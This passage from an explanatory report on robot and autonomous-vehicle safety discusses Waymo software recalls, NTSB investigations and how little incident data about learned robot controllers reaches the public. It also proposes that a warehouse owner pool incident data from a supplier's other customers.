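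Waymo has since recalled software for other unusual situations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, and NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) covers up to 3,871 vehicles. Even a gate with twelve criteria and millions of miles of data misses hazards, so approval must remain provisional.

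### How little the public knows about robot incidents

Outsiders could follow the Waymo case because the violations happened on public roads, where a television station showed one and a school district counted them. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* also lists open cases, including a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old in Santa Monica in January 2026. A robot that hits someone in a private warehouse may have no witnesses outside the company.

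Employers in the United States must report deaths and the most serious injuries at work to safety authorities, but records of near misses usually stay within the company. Employers also need not state in an injury report whether a trained model was controlling the robot. For robots in homes, the public depends largely on what owners and manufacturers choose to disclose. One of the few public accounts of a serious humanoid malfunction comes from a disputed lawsuit, which alleges that a robot at Figure AI gashed a refrigerator door.

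It is unconfirmed whether a robot with a learned controller seriously injured anyone at work or at home in 2026. The lack of well-documented cases is weak evidence of safety, because few such robots work near people and companies have little duty to publish what goes wrong.

The owner of the hypothetical warehouse could partly make up for this by requiring the supplier, in the purchase contract, to share incident and exposure data from all its customers. A controller that causes one harmful contact every 25 years in this warehouse would cause about two a year across 50 similar ones, and each owner could learn from those before one happened in its own warehouse.
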